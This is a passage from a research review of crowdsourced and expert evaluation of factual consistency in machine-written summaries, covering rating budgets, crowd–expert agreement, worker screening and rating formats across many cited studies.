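Other researchers appear to recommend the opposite. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters. They concluded that adding raters is often more effective than adding items, and that the best number of raters is usually above ten per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) present this result to a wider audience and warn that the usual one to five raters per item are often not enough.

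Their simulations start with people's answers to a question about each item in a set, such as whether a social media comment is toxic. Two models answer the same question. Model A's answers follow the same distribution as people's answers, so if 70% of people would call a comment toxic, A does so 70% of the time. Model B's answers follow that distribution mixed with random noise. The simulations count how many human ratings it takes to show that A is better, using budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings and panels of one to 500 raters.

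The best way to spread the ratings depends on the metric used to compare models. Accuracy is how often a model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. Total variation measures how far the model's distribution of answers is from the human one. The table gives the smallest budget that produced a significant result when B's distribution was 30% noise, and the best panel size for that budget.

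| Question | Accuracy: ratings needed | Accuracy: best panel | Total variation: ratings needed | Total variation: best panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this comment toxic? | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Is this chatbot conversation safe? | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Is this text offensive? (raters in 21 countries) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job-related tweets, 5 possible answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
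| Job-related tweets, 12 possible answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two ratings per item were best in four of the five cases. The exception had 12 possible answers, which can spread the ratings so thinly that finding the most common answer takes many of them. The large panels are needed for total variation. Suppose people split 70 to 30 over a comment, model A splits about the same way, and model B splits 50 to 50. A single answer from each can't show these splits. With 100 answers from people and 100 from each model, A's split will be close to the human one, and B's will be about 20 points away.

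Korn and Welty make the same distinction, advising more items if the goal is to match the majority's answer and more raters if it is to capture the range of opinion. Homan and colleagues, who worked with numerical ratings, also found that the best division depended on the measure. More raters were better for measuring how far a model's answers were from people's average answer, while more items were better for counting how often one model came closer than the other.

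These results all come from simulations. Pandita and colleagues hadn't tested their recommendations by collecting new ratings. The simulated models also answer every question as many times as there are raters, whereas a summarizer in a typical factuality study writes one summary per article.

### What changes when the simulation tracks workers

Those simulations treated every rating as coming from a different person. In May 2026, the same team removed that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They used bootstrapping, which creates artificial studies by repeatedly drawing items and workers from real data, where the same item or worker can be drawn more than once.

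The researchers needed data sets that recorded who gave each rating. DICES contains 350 chatbot conversations, and each of its 123 raters judged all of them for safety. The Stanford toxicity data set has 107,620 comments and 17,280 raters, who worked in batches of 20 comments. D3code has 4,554 texts that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness, but the researchers analyzed it only without tracking who gave each rating.

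Without tracking, the simulation draws a set of items and then draws raters separately for each one, so a strict rater's habits don't carry over from one item to the next. With tracking, it preserves these habits across items. For DICES, it draws one set of raters and uses their ratings of every selected conversation. For the toxicity data, it draws batches, then comments and raters within each batch. In both versions, model A's answers are a fresh draw of human ratings. Model B's are drawn the same way, and then the simulation randomly alters a fraction of them.

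The next table shows the results when that fraction was 30%. Distribution error is the average difference between a model's distribution of answers and the human distribution.

| Data and measure | Workers tracked? | Ratings needed | Best panel | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | No | 5,000 | 40 | 0.019 |
| | Yes | 5,000 | 40 | 0.045 |
| DICES, distribution error | No | 1,000 | 40 | 0.020 |
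| | Yes | 1,000 | 100 | 0.032 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | No | 500 | 1 | 0.035 |
| | Yes | 2,500 | 1 | 0.009 |
| Toxicity, distribution error | No | 500 | 9 | 0.011 |
| | Yes | 1,000 | 20 | 0.034 |

Tracking workers either raised the p-value at the same budget or increased the number of ratings needed. The fivefold increase for accuracy on the toxicity data is rough because the simulation tried only a few budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. The true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. When 20% of answers were altered, accuracy on DICES reached significance with 25,000 ratings if workers weren't tracked, but didn't reach it even with 50,000 if they were.

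These results support Steen and Markert's warning about treating ratings as independent. They are weaker evidence for large panels, because in the tracked version of DICES every rater rates every selected conversation, so the only way to add workers is to enlarge the panel. In the toxicity data, where each new batch brings new workers, one rating per comment remained best for accuracy even with tracking, though more items and ratings were needed.

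### When ratings are the score and when they are the reference

The two sets of recommendations mostly address different problems. Steen and Markert's workers rate what the systems wrote, and a system's score is its average rating. Pandita and colleagues' raters answer the same questions as the models, without seeing the models' answers, and the raters' answers are the reference for scoring the models. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that if people rate a model's outputs directly, there are no reference data and the comparison needs another measure.

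A comparison of two summarizers belongs to the first kind, because the researchers want the average share of each system's summaries that workers approve. The variance formula applies, so the best use of 300 ratings per system is to rate 300 summaries once each, with the work divided evenly among many people. For example, sixty workers could each rate both systems' summaries of five articles. Collecting more than one rating per summary would be useful only if the researchers wanted something other than an average, such as the share of summaries on which readers disagree.

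A practical drawback of single ratings is that they give no information about agreement, so researchers can't calculate alpha or use the ratings to estimate each worker's reliability. Having several workers rate a small share of the summaries solves most of this problem. If three workers rate each of 30 summaries from a system and one worker rates each of the other 270, the study needs 360 ratings instead of 300. Researchers should then average the ratings for each summary before averaging across summaries, because some summaries have more ratings than others.

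The second kind of study includes benchmarks for automatic error detectors. Researchers collect a fixed set of summaries, have people label each one as consistent or inconsistent, and score detectors by how often they agree with the labels, so a wrong label counts against a detector that is right. Even so, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that collecting one label per item, rather than several, is best for picking the better of two yes-or-no classifiers if the total number of labels is large enough. A numerical search over more than four billion combinations of settings found no exception for small totals.

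The reason is similar to the one for system scores. If each label is right with probability q, labeling errors shrink the expected gap between two classifiers to 2q − 1 times its true size. Taking a majority vote of three labels per item multiplies the measured gap by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is 1.32 when workers are right 80% of the time and is never more than 1.5. Using the same number of labels to label three times as many items once each reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73, so it always helps more.

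Dorner and Hardt list exceptions, and some of them are common in work on factuality. One is when researchers need to know how accurate a detector is, not just which detector is better. If labels are right 80% of the time and mistakes are independent, a detector that is 90% accurate will appear to be 74% accurate. Using the majority vote of three workers raises the apparent accuracy to 82%, and using nine raises it to 88%. Paying several workers to label each summary is also worthwhile when summaries are scarce, or when other researchers will use the individual labels to study or train detectors.

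The proof also assumes that for every item, a worker is more likely to be right than wrong. Subtle factual errors break this assumption. If most workers overlook an error, a detector that finds it will lose points, and the benchmark could favor a detector that makes the same mistakes as the workers. Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels for a small sample and using them to improve the instructions and the choice of workers. For factual errors, experts need to check that sample too, since workers can make the same mistakes as each other.

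## Do combined crowd ratings agree with experts?

Adding workers to a panel makes its verdict more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. Ratings are reliable if a second group of workers would give the same answers, and valid if the answers are right. Suppose a summary says that the Mill Street bridge was built in 1931, a date the article doesn't give, and each worker has a 20% chance of noticing. Under majority vote, these are the results:

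| Panel size | Two separate panels reach the same verdict | A panel correctly flags the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 10% |
| 9 | 96% | 2% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 0.04% |

The largest panels are almost perfectly reliable and almost always wrong. To measure validity, researchers have compared crowd ratings with expert labels.

### The system that read well

*Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky* (Gillick and Liu, 2010) used Mechanical Turk workers to repeat part of an expert evaluation of news summaries from the 2009 Text Analysis Conference, a research competition for language software. The repeat covered eight systems and 44 topics. Each summary condensed ten articles into 100 words. Two workers scored each summary from 1 to 10, at $0.07 per task. To save time, they read two expert-written summaries of the topic instead of the ten articles.

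The workers gave the highest score for overall quality to a system that the experts had placed sixth. That system copied the opening sentences of the most recent article, so its summaries read smoothly, and both groups rated its language best. Gillick and Liu concluded that the workers had trouble separating content from readability, and that more ratings per summary probably wouldn't fix the ranking. The average scores support them, since the rank correlation between the two groups is 0.62 with all eight systems and 0.96 without the copying system. Most of the disagreement therefore came from one system with an unusual style.

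The workers' scores were also noisy. Differences between workers accounted for 44% of the variance in their overall scores, while differences between systems accounted for only 5%. For the experts, the figures were 28% and 13%. The experts weren't very consistent either. When the same expert scored two identical summaries, the scores matched in only 119 of 226 cases.

The workers may have looked more reliable than they were because the researchers warned that they would reject anyone's work if their scores deviated from the other workers' average. This rewards guessing what others will say, which can increase agreement without improving accuracy.

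The study gives reason for caution about crowd ratings in general, but it provides little evidence about how well crowds judge factual errors. The workers were not asked about factual consistency, and they couldn't have checked it without the articles.

### SummEval's workers and experts

Ten years later, *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) showed workers the source articles. Five Mechanical Turk workers and three experts rated 16 systems' summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles on five-point scales for consistency with the article, coherence, fluency and relevance. Two of the experts had published papers on summarization, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it.

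The workers' average scores had almost no correlation with the experts', although the workers agreed with each other reasonably well. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49, compared with 0.41 for the experts' first round, so on these coefficients alone the workers would have seemed more trustworthy. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after they reviewed their largest disagreements, but they could see each other's scores during this review, so some of the increase may reflect conformity.

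The near-zero correlation between crowd and expert ratings isn't specific to consistency. The experts gave most systems an average consistency score of at least 4.8 out of 5, and systems that copied whole sentences scored 4.97 or more. Only two systems did badly, at 3.27 and 3.40. When almost every summary scores close to 5, even fairly careful workers' ratings can correlate weakly with the experts' because the experts' scores vary so little.

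The five example summaries that Fabbri and colleagues printed are more informative. These are their average consistency scores:

| Summary | Experts | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Accurate but repetitive | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Factual errors and unclear pronouns | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Reference summary with links to other stories | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Reference summary with an unsupported date | 1.7 | 3.4 |

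The workers gave their lowest consistency score to an accurate summary that repeated itself. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the disagreement, so they aren't a representative sample. But they suggest that workers, as in 2010, formed one impression of a summary and let it influence every answer.

### Rechecking the labels

More recent studies have looked for mistakes in existing collections of consistency labels. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (*Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, 2024) took 160 examples from each of four collections, including the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues' trained annotators had labelled. Two language models judged every example. When their combined verdict contradicted the original label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either answer, then discussed any disagreement. They overturned 16.9% of the labels on the BBC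 summaries and between 6.2% and 21.2% in the other collections. The true error rates may be higher, because nobody rechecked the labels that the language models agreed with.

The same researchers had three Mechanical Turk workers judge each of 400 examples. Workers needed 50 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97%, but didn't have to pass a test. The researchers rejected and replaced 49% of the submitted work, mostly because the explanations were meaningless or copied. Even with the replacements, Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.07. By majority vote, the workers rated 76% of the examples consistent, compared with about 37% in the original collections. Of the examples that all three workers approved, 38% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels. That figure would have been at least 50% if the workers had answered at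 random, so unanimous approval was weak evidence of consistency.

A successor study, *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), covered more collections, with 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks for programs that check facts against a document. The researchers used language models to pick out 344 suspicious labels, then examined these by hand. They judged 117 labels wrong (6.7% of all examples) and another 159 examples ambiguous (9.1%). In the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the number of supported examples rose from 47 to 62, and the number of unsupported ones fell from 47 to 21. The original labels there had mostly been too strict, unlike those from Nahum and colleagues' workers, which had been too lenient.

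Both studies found that correcting the labels changed which programs ranked highest. In Nahum and colleagues' test of nine models, GPT-4 rose from third to first, and a small model trained on the original labels fell from second to eighth. In Seo and colleagues' test, MiniCheck, a specialized checker, fell from second to fifth. The first result probably makes GPT-4 look better than it is, because GPT-4 was one of the two models used to choose which labels to recheck. Changing labels only where those models disagreed with them can only raise the models' combined accuracy.

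### Experts miss errors too

When the two experts in Nahum and colleagues' study changed their labels after discussion, 69% of the changes were from consistent to inconsistent, so usually one expert had found an error that the other had missed.

*STORYSUMM* examined this problem more closely, using 96 summaries of short stories. It first asked four Mechanical Turk workers and four freelancers from the hiring site Upwork whether each summary was faithful. A summary passed within a group if at least three of the four members approved it. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries and the freelancers passed 64%, while the researchers judged 45% faithful.

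Three freelancers then checked the summaries sentence by sentence. Their kappa was 0.85, which most researchers would take as proof of good labels, and they found 35 faulty summaries. The researchers combined these with the errors they had found themselves and with others that a third group found after reading a list of possible errors written by GPT-4. The total rose to 60 faulty summaries, so the freelancers had missed 25 of them despite agreeing almost perfectly. The researchers had also missed 11 that the freelancers had caught, and before discussion, all three researchers had agreed on only 46% of the summaries. (The total may include some false alarms, since it counts every summary that either the freelancers or the researchers considered faulty.)

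Even specialists make many mistakes when checking is laborious. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists with PhD-level training checked research reports written by language models on topics in the specialists' own fields. The reports included hidden claims with known answers, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Four out of five hidden claims contained a planted error, so the specialists misjudged at least 24% of the planted errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they reviewed objections from increasingly capable AI checkers. This task was harder than checking a summary, because the evidence could be anywhere in the scientific literature. Still, the results show that experts can be much better at judging a specific objection than at finding errors unaided.

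Expert labels are a better standard than crowd labels, but they are still imperfect. If experts and workers miss the same errors, the measured share of errors that workers catch will be too high. If a worker catches an error that the experts missed, the worker's correct flag counts as a false alarm.

### Crowds that matched experts

Some crowds have agreed with experts much more closely. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had Mechanical Turk workers judge 2,250 summaries sentence by sentence and name the type of each error. The workers completed a tutorial, had to score above 85% on a test, and encountered planted errors throughout the task. Cohen's kappa between the majority of three workers and one expert was 0.86, compared with the 0.74 that Falke and colleagues had reached with nine workers. Kappa between individual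 workers was only 0.58, so combining their ratings removed many individual mistakes.

That comparison used 201 data points from just 20 summaries, with one expert's judgments as the standard. Across the full collection, 60% of the summaries contained at least one error, so workers had less reason to grow complacent than if they had seen one faulty summary in twenty.

Dreyer and colleagues, who also tested their workers, compared the shares of summaries that workers and professional annotators considered factual. The two shares were highly correlated, even though the workers saw only part of each article and the professionals read all of it. This is good evidence that the workers could tell more factual groups of summaries from less factual ones, but not that they found most of the errors. Workers who missed half the errors in every group would still rank the groups correctly.

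Testing workers doesn't guarantee that they will agree with experts. In *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022), workers who passed a two-stage selection agreed strongly with each other but matched the experts less well than the researchers had expected. Experts also aren't always the better annotators. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) compared the two groups on several tasks. The expert did worse at describing sounds because the crowd supplied many more descriptions.

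### Errors that workers miss

Workers often overlook small details. In *STORYSUMM*, the errors that every method caught tended to involve main events, such as a false claim that a character had agreed to something. The errors that some methods missed were subtler. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband insults her, but in the summary, the same man does both. Both events did happen in the story, so a reader who checks only for that will approve the summary.

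Long texts make such details harder to check. *LongEval* (2023) describes a qualification test in which workers looked for planted errors in long summaries. Mechanical Turk workers with the site's "Master" qualification were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and their kappa was 0.15. Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

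In the DeFacto data from *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, workers agreed much less about distortions of the article (alpha 0.19) than about added information (0.56). They also reported distortions less often, in 22% of summaries compared with 59% for additions. If the 100 summaries used to measure agreement were typical, this difference in frequency could explain the lower alpha even if workers judged both kinds of error equally well, but they would have to have caught 91% of errors and falsely flagged 17% of the other summaries. Nearly three-quarters of the reported distortions would then be false alarms. Otherwise, workers were worse at judging distortions. Either way, the reports of distortions aren't very trustworthy.

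Some of that disagreement may be about how to categorize an error. If a summary says that Deputy Mayor Tom Hale opposed the bridge closure, two workers might agree that this is wrong, but one might say it distorts who opposed the closure and the other that it adds someone the article never mentions.

Outside knowledge causes other mistakes. A worker from Harwick who knows that the bridge dates from 1931 may approve the unsupported date, even though it is an error under the strict rule. Outside knowledge can also lead a worker to a correct approval that looks wrong to someone without that knowledge. Seo and colleagues describe a football summary that uses "Red Devils" where the article uses "United". A fan knows that both names refer to Manchester United, but another reader may find no support for the claim.

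Unclear rules may help explain why Wang and colleagues' workers agreed less about BBC summaries than about CNN and Daily Mail ones. The BBC summaries condense an article into a single, heavily reworded sentence, so readers often have to decide how much the article implies. Without instructions on how much inference to allow, careful workers can apply different rules.

### Assertive wording hides errors

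The tone of a text can also affect whether people notice its mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some outputs, an instruction told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, and for others to sound authoritative and persuasive. Workers on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific didn't see these instructions. They marked whether each output misrepresented the material in the request, and the researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. These are the error rates each group found, leaving out cases where the model refused to answer:

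| Style | Workers | Researchers | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 58% |
| No style instruction | 5.0% | 15.2% | 33% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 13% |

The workers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. The last column divides the workers' error rate by the researchers'. If none of the workers' flags were false, this ratio is the share of errors they caught. Any false flags would make the real share lower.

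The researchers' sample was small. Their percentages correspond to 11 errors in 57 assertive outputs and 7 in 48 cautious ones, so the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance. The workers rated about 300 outputs per style, and the drop from 8.5% to 2.6% in their ratings is much less likely to be due to chance. The results were similar when workers checked whether the outputs were true in the real world.

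These workers weren't simply careless. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues checked workers' attention by including outputs written for a different request, and workers rated these lower more than 97% of the time. A worker who passes this check has read the text but may still miss a confidently stated mistake.

Suppose system A hedges its claims, system B states everything firmly, and 20% of each system's summaries are faulty. With the catch rates in the table and no false flags, workers would flag 11.6% of A's summaries and 2.6% of B's. B would appear nine percentage points more accurate, even though both systems are equally accurate.

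### Do the errors cancel out in a comparison?

When researchers compare systems' scores, workers' mistakes cancel only if both the catch rate and the false-flag rate are the same for every system. A common defense of crowd ratings assumes that they are.

Small differences in these rates can matter. Suppose again that 20% of each system's summaries are faulty. If workers catch 60% of A's errors and 50% of B's, B gains a two-point lead. If they instead catch errors equally well but falsely flag 10% of A's sound summaries and 5% of B's, B leads by four points. The difference in false flags matters more because it applies to the 80% of summaries that are sound. A system that writes clumsily or paraphrases heavily could therefore draw more false flags and lose a comparison, even if workers find its errors just as easily.

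Catch rates probably differ between systems because the systems make different kinds of errors. Pagnoni and colleagues found that older neural summarizers produced a larger share of ungrammatical sentences, while more of the errors in newer ones, such as BART, involved pronouns and the links between statements. A reader notices a garbled sentence at once, but may have to go back to the article to see that "he" refers to the wrong man. In *STORYSUMM*, all three freelancers caught the error in four of ChatGPT's five faulty summaries, but in only two of GPT-4's nine. These samples are tiny, but the results are consistent with a difference between systems. *Verify with Caution* (2025) reports a similar problem with automatic checkers, which misjudge systems' factual accuracy by inconsistent amounts.

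One way to test a result is to calculate how much the catch rates would have to differ to produce it if the systems were equally accurate. In the running example, workers flagged 12% of A's summaries and 18% of B's. Assuming they never flag sound summaries, the systems could be equally accurate if workers caught 40% of A's errors and 60% of B's, which is quite plausible for systems with different styles. Falke and colleagues' workers flagged 8% of one system's summaries and 26% of another's. The catch rates would have to differ by a factor of more than three to produce that gap, so they are a much less likely explanation.

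Researchers can also measure the catch rates, but this takes a lot of expert reading. If experts find 20 faulty summaries from each system, the difference between the two catch rates has a standard error of about 15 points, too large to distinguish 40% from 60% reliably. If 10% of summaries are faulty, finding 20 means reading about 200 summaries per system, so a study of 100 articles usually can't show that worker errors cancel. The assumption that they do is most reasonable when the systems are nearly identical, such as two versions of one model that write in the same style.

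### When careful readers disagree

Two readers can disagree about a summary without either making a mistake. An example is the summary "The Harwick council outvoted Mayor Ruiz." The article says that the council voted 6 to 3 for the closure and that the mayor opposed it, but not whether she had a vote. One reader may accept "outvoted" as a loose description of losing the argument, while another may insist that it means she voted. Nothing else in the article would settle the question.

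Seo and colleagues sorted their 159 ambiguous examples by the main cause of the ambiguity. In 38%, the document gave incomplete or indirect information, as with the mayor's vote. In 30%, the wording had more than one reasonable meaning, and in 20%, the answer depended on knowledge from outside the document. Another 10% depended on how precise a number had to be, such as whether "1,000" is acceptable for 1,000.3.

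An average preserves such disagreement better than a majority vote. If half of a large crowd accepts "outvoted", a score of 0.5 describes readers' reactions more accurately than a verdict of 0 or 1. This helps researchers who want to know how often the public will find a system's summaries misleading. But a plain error that half the workers overlooked could produce the same score, and a reader who sees only the average can't tell the two cases apart.

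To distinguish oversights from ambiguous cases, researchers can show the raters the relevant passage and ask them to reconsider. Raters who overlooked something will usually change their minds. Nahum and colleagues' experts resolved almost all their disagreements through discussion, which raised their kappa from 0.49 to 0.85. If raters understand each other's reasons and still disagree, the case is probably ambiguous. Raters should record their reasons before the discussion, so that a confident colleague can't simply talk them out of a sound objection.

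Researchers who want to measure factual consistency under one definition should decide how to treat common ambiguities before collecting ratings, and put those rules in the instructions. They can then report the remaining ambiguous cases separately. For example, if 82 of a system's 100 summaries are clearly consistent, nine are clearly faulty and nine are ambiguous, its score is between 82% and 91%, depending on how strict the definition is. This nine-point range is wider than the six-point gap between A and B, so the result of a comparison that close could depend on how the researchers treat ambiguous cases.

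## Which screening and task designs improve the ratings?

Researchers who used Mechanical Turk could choose which workers to admit and what to show them. Many of these choices make workers agree with one another more often, but few studies have tested whether they also help workers catch more errors.

### Filters, tests and trial rounds

Researchers usually first filtered workers by location and past record. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* required workers to have an approval rate of at least 98% and 500 approved tasks, and to be located in one of five English-speaking countries. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang and colleagues required a 99% approval rate, more than 1,000 approved tasks and a location in the United States.

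Even the stricter filter let in many careless workers. Of the 200 people Zhang and colleagues tested, 62 failed an attention check, which told them in highlighted text to ignore the question and select particular answers. Approval rates may reveal so little because requesters are reluctant to reject bad work. Zhang and colleagues rejected nobody, so even the 62 who failed had another approved task added to their records.

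The attention check was part of a qualification test. Workers studied definitions and examples, then restated the instructions in their own words. They then answered six yes-or-no questions about each of three summaries, including whether the summary was faithful to its article. The researchers compared these answers with their own and passed workers who made at most one mistake.

Those who passed could go on to a trial round of ten tasks, which took about an hour. They rated 40 summaries from 1 to 10 for how well each captured the article's most important information, and everyone who finished the round passed.

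| Stage | Workers remaining |
|---|---|
| Met the filters and took the test | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake | 26 |
| Started the trial round | 19 |
| Finished the trial round | 12 |

The whole process cost $514 including Amazon's fees, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers. The researchers report that the test paid only $2 an hour and the trial round paid $7.50.

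Even after the trial round, one of the 12 workers usually submitted scores in less time than most people would need to read the article. Removing this worker raised Krippendorff's alpha for the group from 0.40 to 0.45.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the 12 workers a new task. Each screen showed a reference summary and four other summaries. Workers compared each of the four with the reference, scoring from 1 to 5 how much of the information in one also appeared in the other. The eight workers who finished within a week had an alpha of 0.53. Among 276 workers who had met the filters but hadn't taken the test, alpha was 0.08. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging about 13 ratings from these untested workers would be as reliable as a single rating from one of the eight.

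Cleaning up the unscreened ratings afterwards worked less well. Grouping workers in fives and taking each group's median raised alpha only to 0.19. Dropping workers who had rushed or had done fewer than three tasks hardly changed alpha. Keeping only the 19% of workers with the highest MACE competence scores raised it to 0.38. A stricter cut-off raised it to 0.75 but left 12 of the 30 tasks without any ratings. The researchers had also paid for the ratings they discarded.

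### High agreement on wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues compared the screened workers' median scores with experts' scores on 50 questions from the same task to check the workers' accuracy. The correlation was 0.03, with a published 95% confidence interval of −0.61 to 0.65, which the researchers considered too wide to support any conclusion. That interval is unusually wide for 50 questions. The standard formula gives roughly −0.25 to 0.31, which would rule out a close match between the workers' and experts' scores.

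The experts were an imperfect standard, since their alpha was 0.52. But their scores can't have been mostly noise, because GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with them.

In one example, the reference summary was about how rare it is for a chief executive to avoid the press, and the other summary read "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." Raters scored how much of the second summary's information appeared in the first, with 1 meaning almost none and 5 meaning all of it. The experts gave a 1. The median was 5 among the screened workers and also among eight workers recruited separately through CloudResearch, a company that vets online participants.

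In an early version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues warned that a shared bias can lead workers to agree on incorrect answers. Selecting workers for agreement can make this worse. Suppose five workers read the same 100 summaries, of which ten contain an obvious error and ten a hidden one. Four workers flag only the obvious errors, while the fifth flags all 20. The four agree with each other on every summary, but the fifth agrees with them on only 90. Dropping the worker with the lowest agreement would therefore remove the only one who found the hidden errors.

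Zhang and colleagues did compare workers' answers with a known standard, but only three of their test questions were about faithfulness, and a worker could get one of them wrong and still pass. A test needs enough subtle errors to identify the workers who catch them. Suppose researchers want to admit people who catch 80% of subtle errors and exclude people who catch 40%. If a test has three planted errors and workers must find at least two, 90% of the better workers pass, but so do 35% of the worse ones. If it has ten and workers must find at least seven, the pass rates are 88% and 5%. The test also needs summaries without errors, or someone who flags everything will pass.

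### Planted checks in a $30,000 study

For *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) used a longer test and kept checking workers after admitting them. They collected 2,025 machine-written summaries of texts ranging from news articles to science fiction stories. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each sentence contained a factual error.

Workers needed a 95% approval rate, 1,000 accepted tasks and a perfect score on a ten-question test that resembled the real work. Someone who answers 90% of such questions correctly has only a 35% chance of passing, compared with 82% for someone who answers 98% correctly. The researchers paid 50% more than the US minimum wage, plus $25 for every 500 consecutive tasks done well.

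The total cost exceeded $30,000, or about $15 per summary. Judging factuality alone would have cost less, because workers also identified the key facts in each text and checked which ones the summaries included. The texts were also long, averaging about 2,100 words.

To make the work easier, the software highlighted the 30% of source sentences most similar to the one being judged. It also showed a language model's verdict on the sentence and a one-line reason. Because some workers might simply accept every verdict, Lee and colleagues made 20% of the tasks attention checks. Each check used an irrelevant sentence that was always wrong, shown with a machine verdict of either "correct" or "incorrect". Workers had to reject the "correct" verdicts and accept the "incorrect" ones. The researchers refused to pay for work that failed the checks and banned repeat offenders. These checks can expose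 workers who accept every verdict, but not those who would overlook a wrong date.

Alpha was 0.28 with highlighting alone. Adding the machine's verdict raised it to 0.55, and adding the reason raised it to 0.63. Lee and colleagues point out that workers didn't accept the verdicts blindly, overturning 19% of those that reported an error and 2.6% of those that didn't.

Even so, the higher agreement is weak evidence of greater accuracy, because all three workers saw the same machine verdict. Workers accepted it 96% of the time. If they had rejected it at random, at the rates Lee and colleagues report, alpha would still have been about 0.57, close to the 0.60 for the full collection. Workers who read carefully and mostly agreed with the machine would produce similar numbers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need some workers to judge the same sentences without seeing the verdicts.

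None of these studies varied the pay while keeping the rest of the design the same, so they don't show how much higher pay improves accuracy.

### Rating scales and best-worst choices

The form of the question also affects how reliable the answers are. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, workers either rated the four systems' summaries from 1 to 5 or picked the most and least consistent, a format called best-worst scaling. The researchers also tried a ten-point scale and a version of best-worst scaling in which workers said how far apart the best and worst summaries were. Three workers judged each block of five articles, and each earned $5 for about 20 minutes' work.

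In the table, alpha shows how well workers agreed about individual summaries, and split-half reliability shows how consistent the systems' scores were.

| Format | CNN and Daily Mail: alpha | CNN and Daily Mail: split-half | BBC: alpha | BBC: split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Ten-point rating | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best and worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
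| Best and worst, plus size of gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

The five-point scale probably did badly on the CNN and Daily Mail articles because most of the summaries were largely accurate and workers gave many of them a 4 or a 5. When a worker gives two summaries a 5, the ratings don't show which is better. Best-worst scaling makes workers pick the best and worst summaries, so it can reveal small differences.

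On the BBC articles, the five-point scale had a slightly higher correlation than the forced-choice format (0.93 versus 0.90). The difference is too small to show that either format is better. The researchers attribute the scale's lead to the wider range of quality, which let workers tell the systems apart without a forced choice. But most of that range came from one system, BERTSUM, which averaged 2.79. The other three scored between 3.29 and 3.43, about as close together as the systems on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. With only four systems, a single weak one can produce a high correlation, so the 0.93 doesn't show that the scale could reliably rank the other three.

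Best-worst choices still varied a good deal from worker to worker. Workers disagreed about whether a summary was best, worst or neither for 75% of the summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. If they had picked at random, they would have disagreed on 84%.

In best-worst choices, workers must call one summary the worst even if all four are consistent with the article. They may pick the clumsiest, and since people often agree about clumsy writing, the system scores could have very high split-half reliability without measuring factual consistency. The researchers had no expert labels to check this against. Best-worst choices also give only a ranking, so an editor can't use them to learn whether the best system makes errors in 2% of its summaries or 20%.

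The researchers didn't test yes-or-no ratings, so it's unclear whether they would work better than the five-point scale. When errors are rare, they could have the same problem, because most summaries would get the same answer. But a clear rule about what counts as an error might make a yes-or-no question easier to answer consistently than a choice between 3 and 4.

### Judging one clause at a time

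Researchers can ask about a smaller piece of text instead of changing the possible answers. *LongEval* compared ratings of whole summaries with yes-or-no judgments of single clauses, using 120 summaries of science fiction stories and medical papers. The summaries averaged more than 200 words. Three Upwork freelancers judged each summary, and its clause-based score was the share of clauses they found supported.

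The three readers' scores for the same summary varied less with clause judgments than with whole-summary ratings, with an average standard deviation of 7.8 points rather than 14.0 on a 100-point scale. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, but clause judgments gave narrower confidence intervals for the systems' scores.

Much of this improvement probably comes from averaging. If readers misjudge 10% of clauses at random, a score based on 20 clauses has a standard deviation of about seven points, because many of the mistakes cancel out. A single overall rating doesn't have this advantage, so the smaller spread doesn't show that readers understood the summaries better. The largest improvement, from 18.5 to 6.8 points on the stories, is also based on comparing new clause judgments with whole-summary ratings from an earlier study, so the readers may have differed as well as the method.

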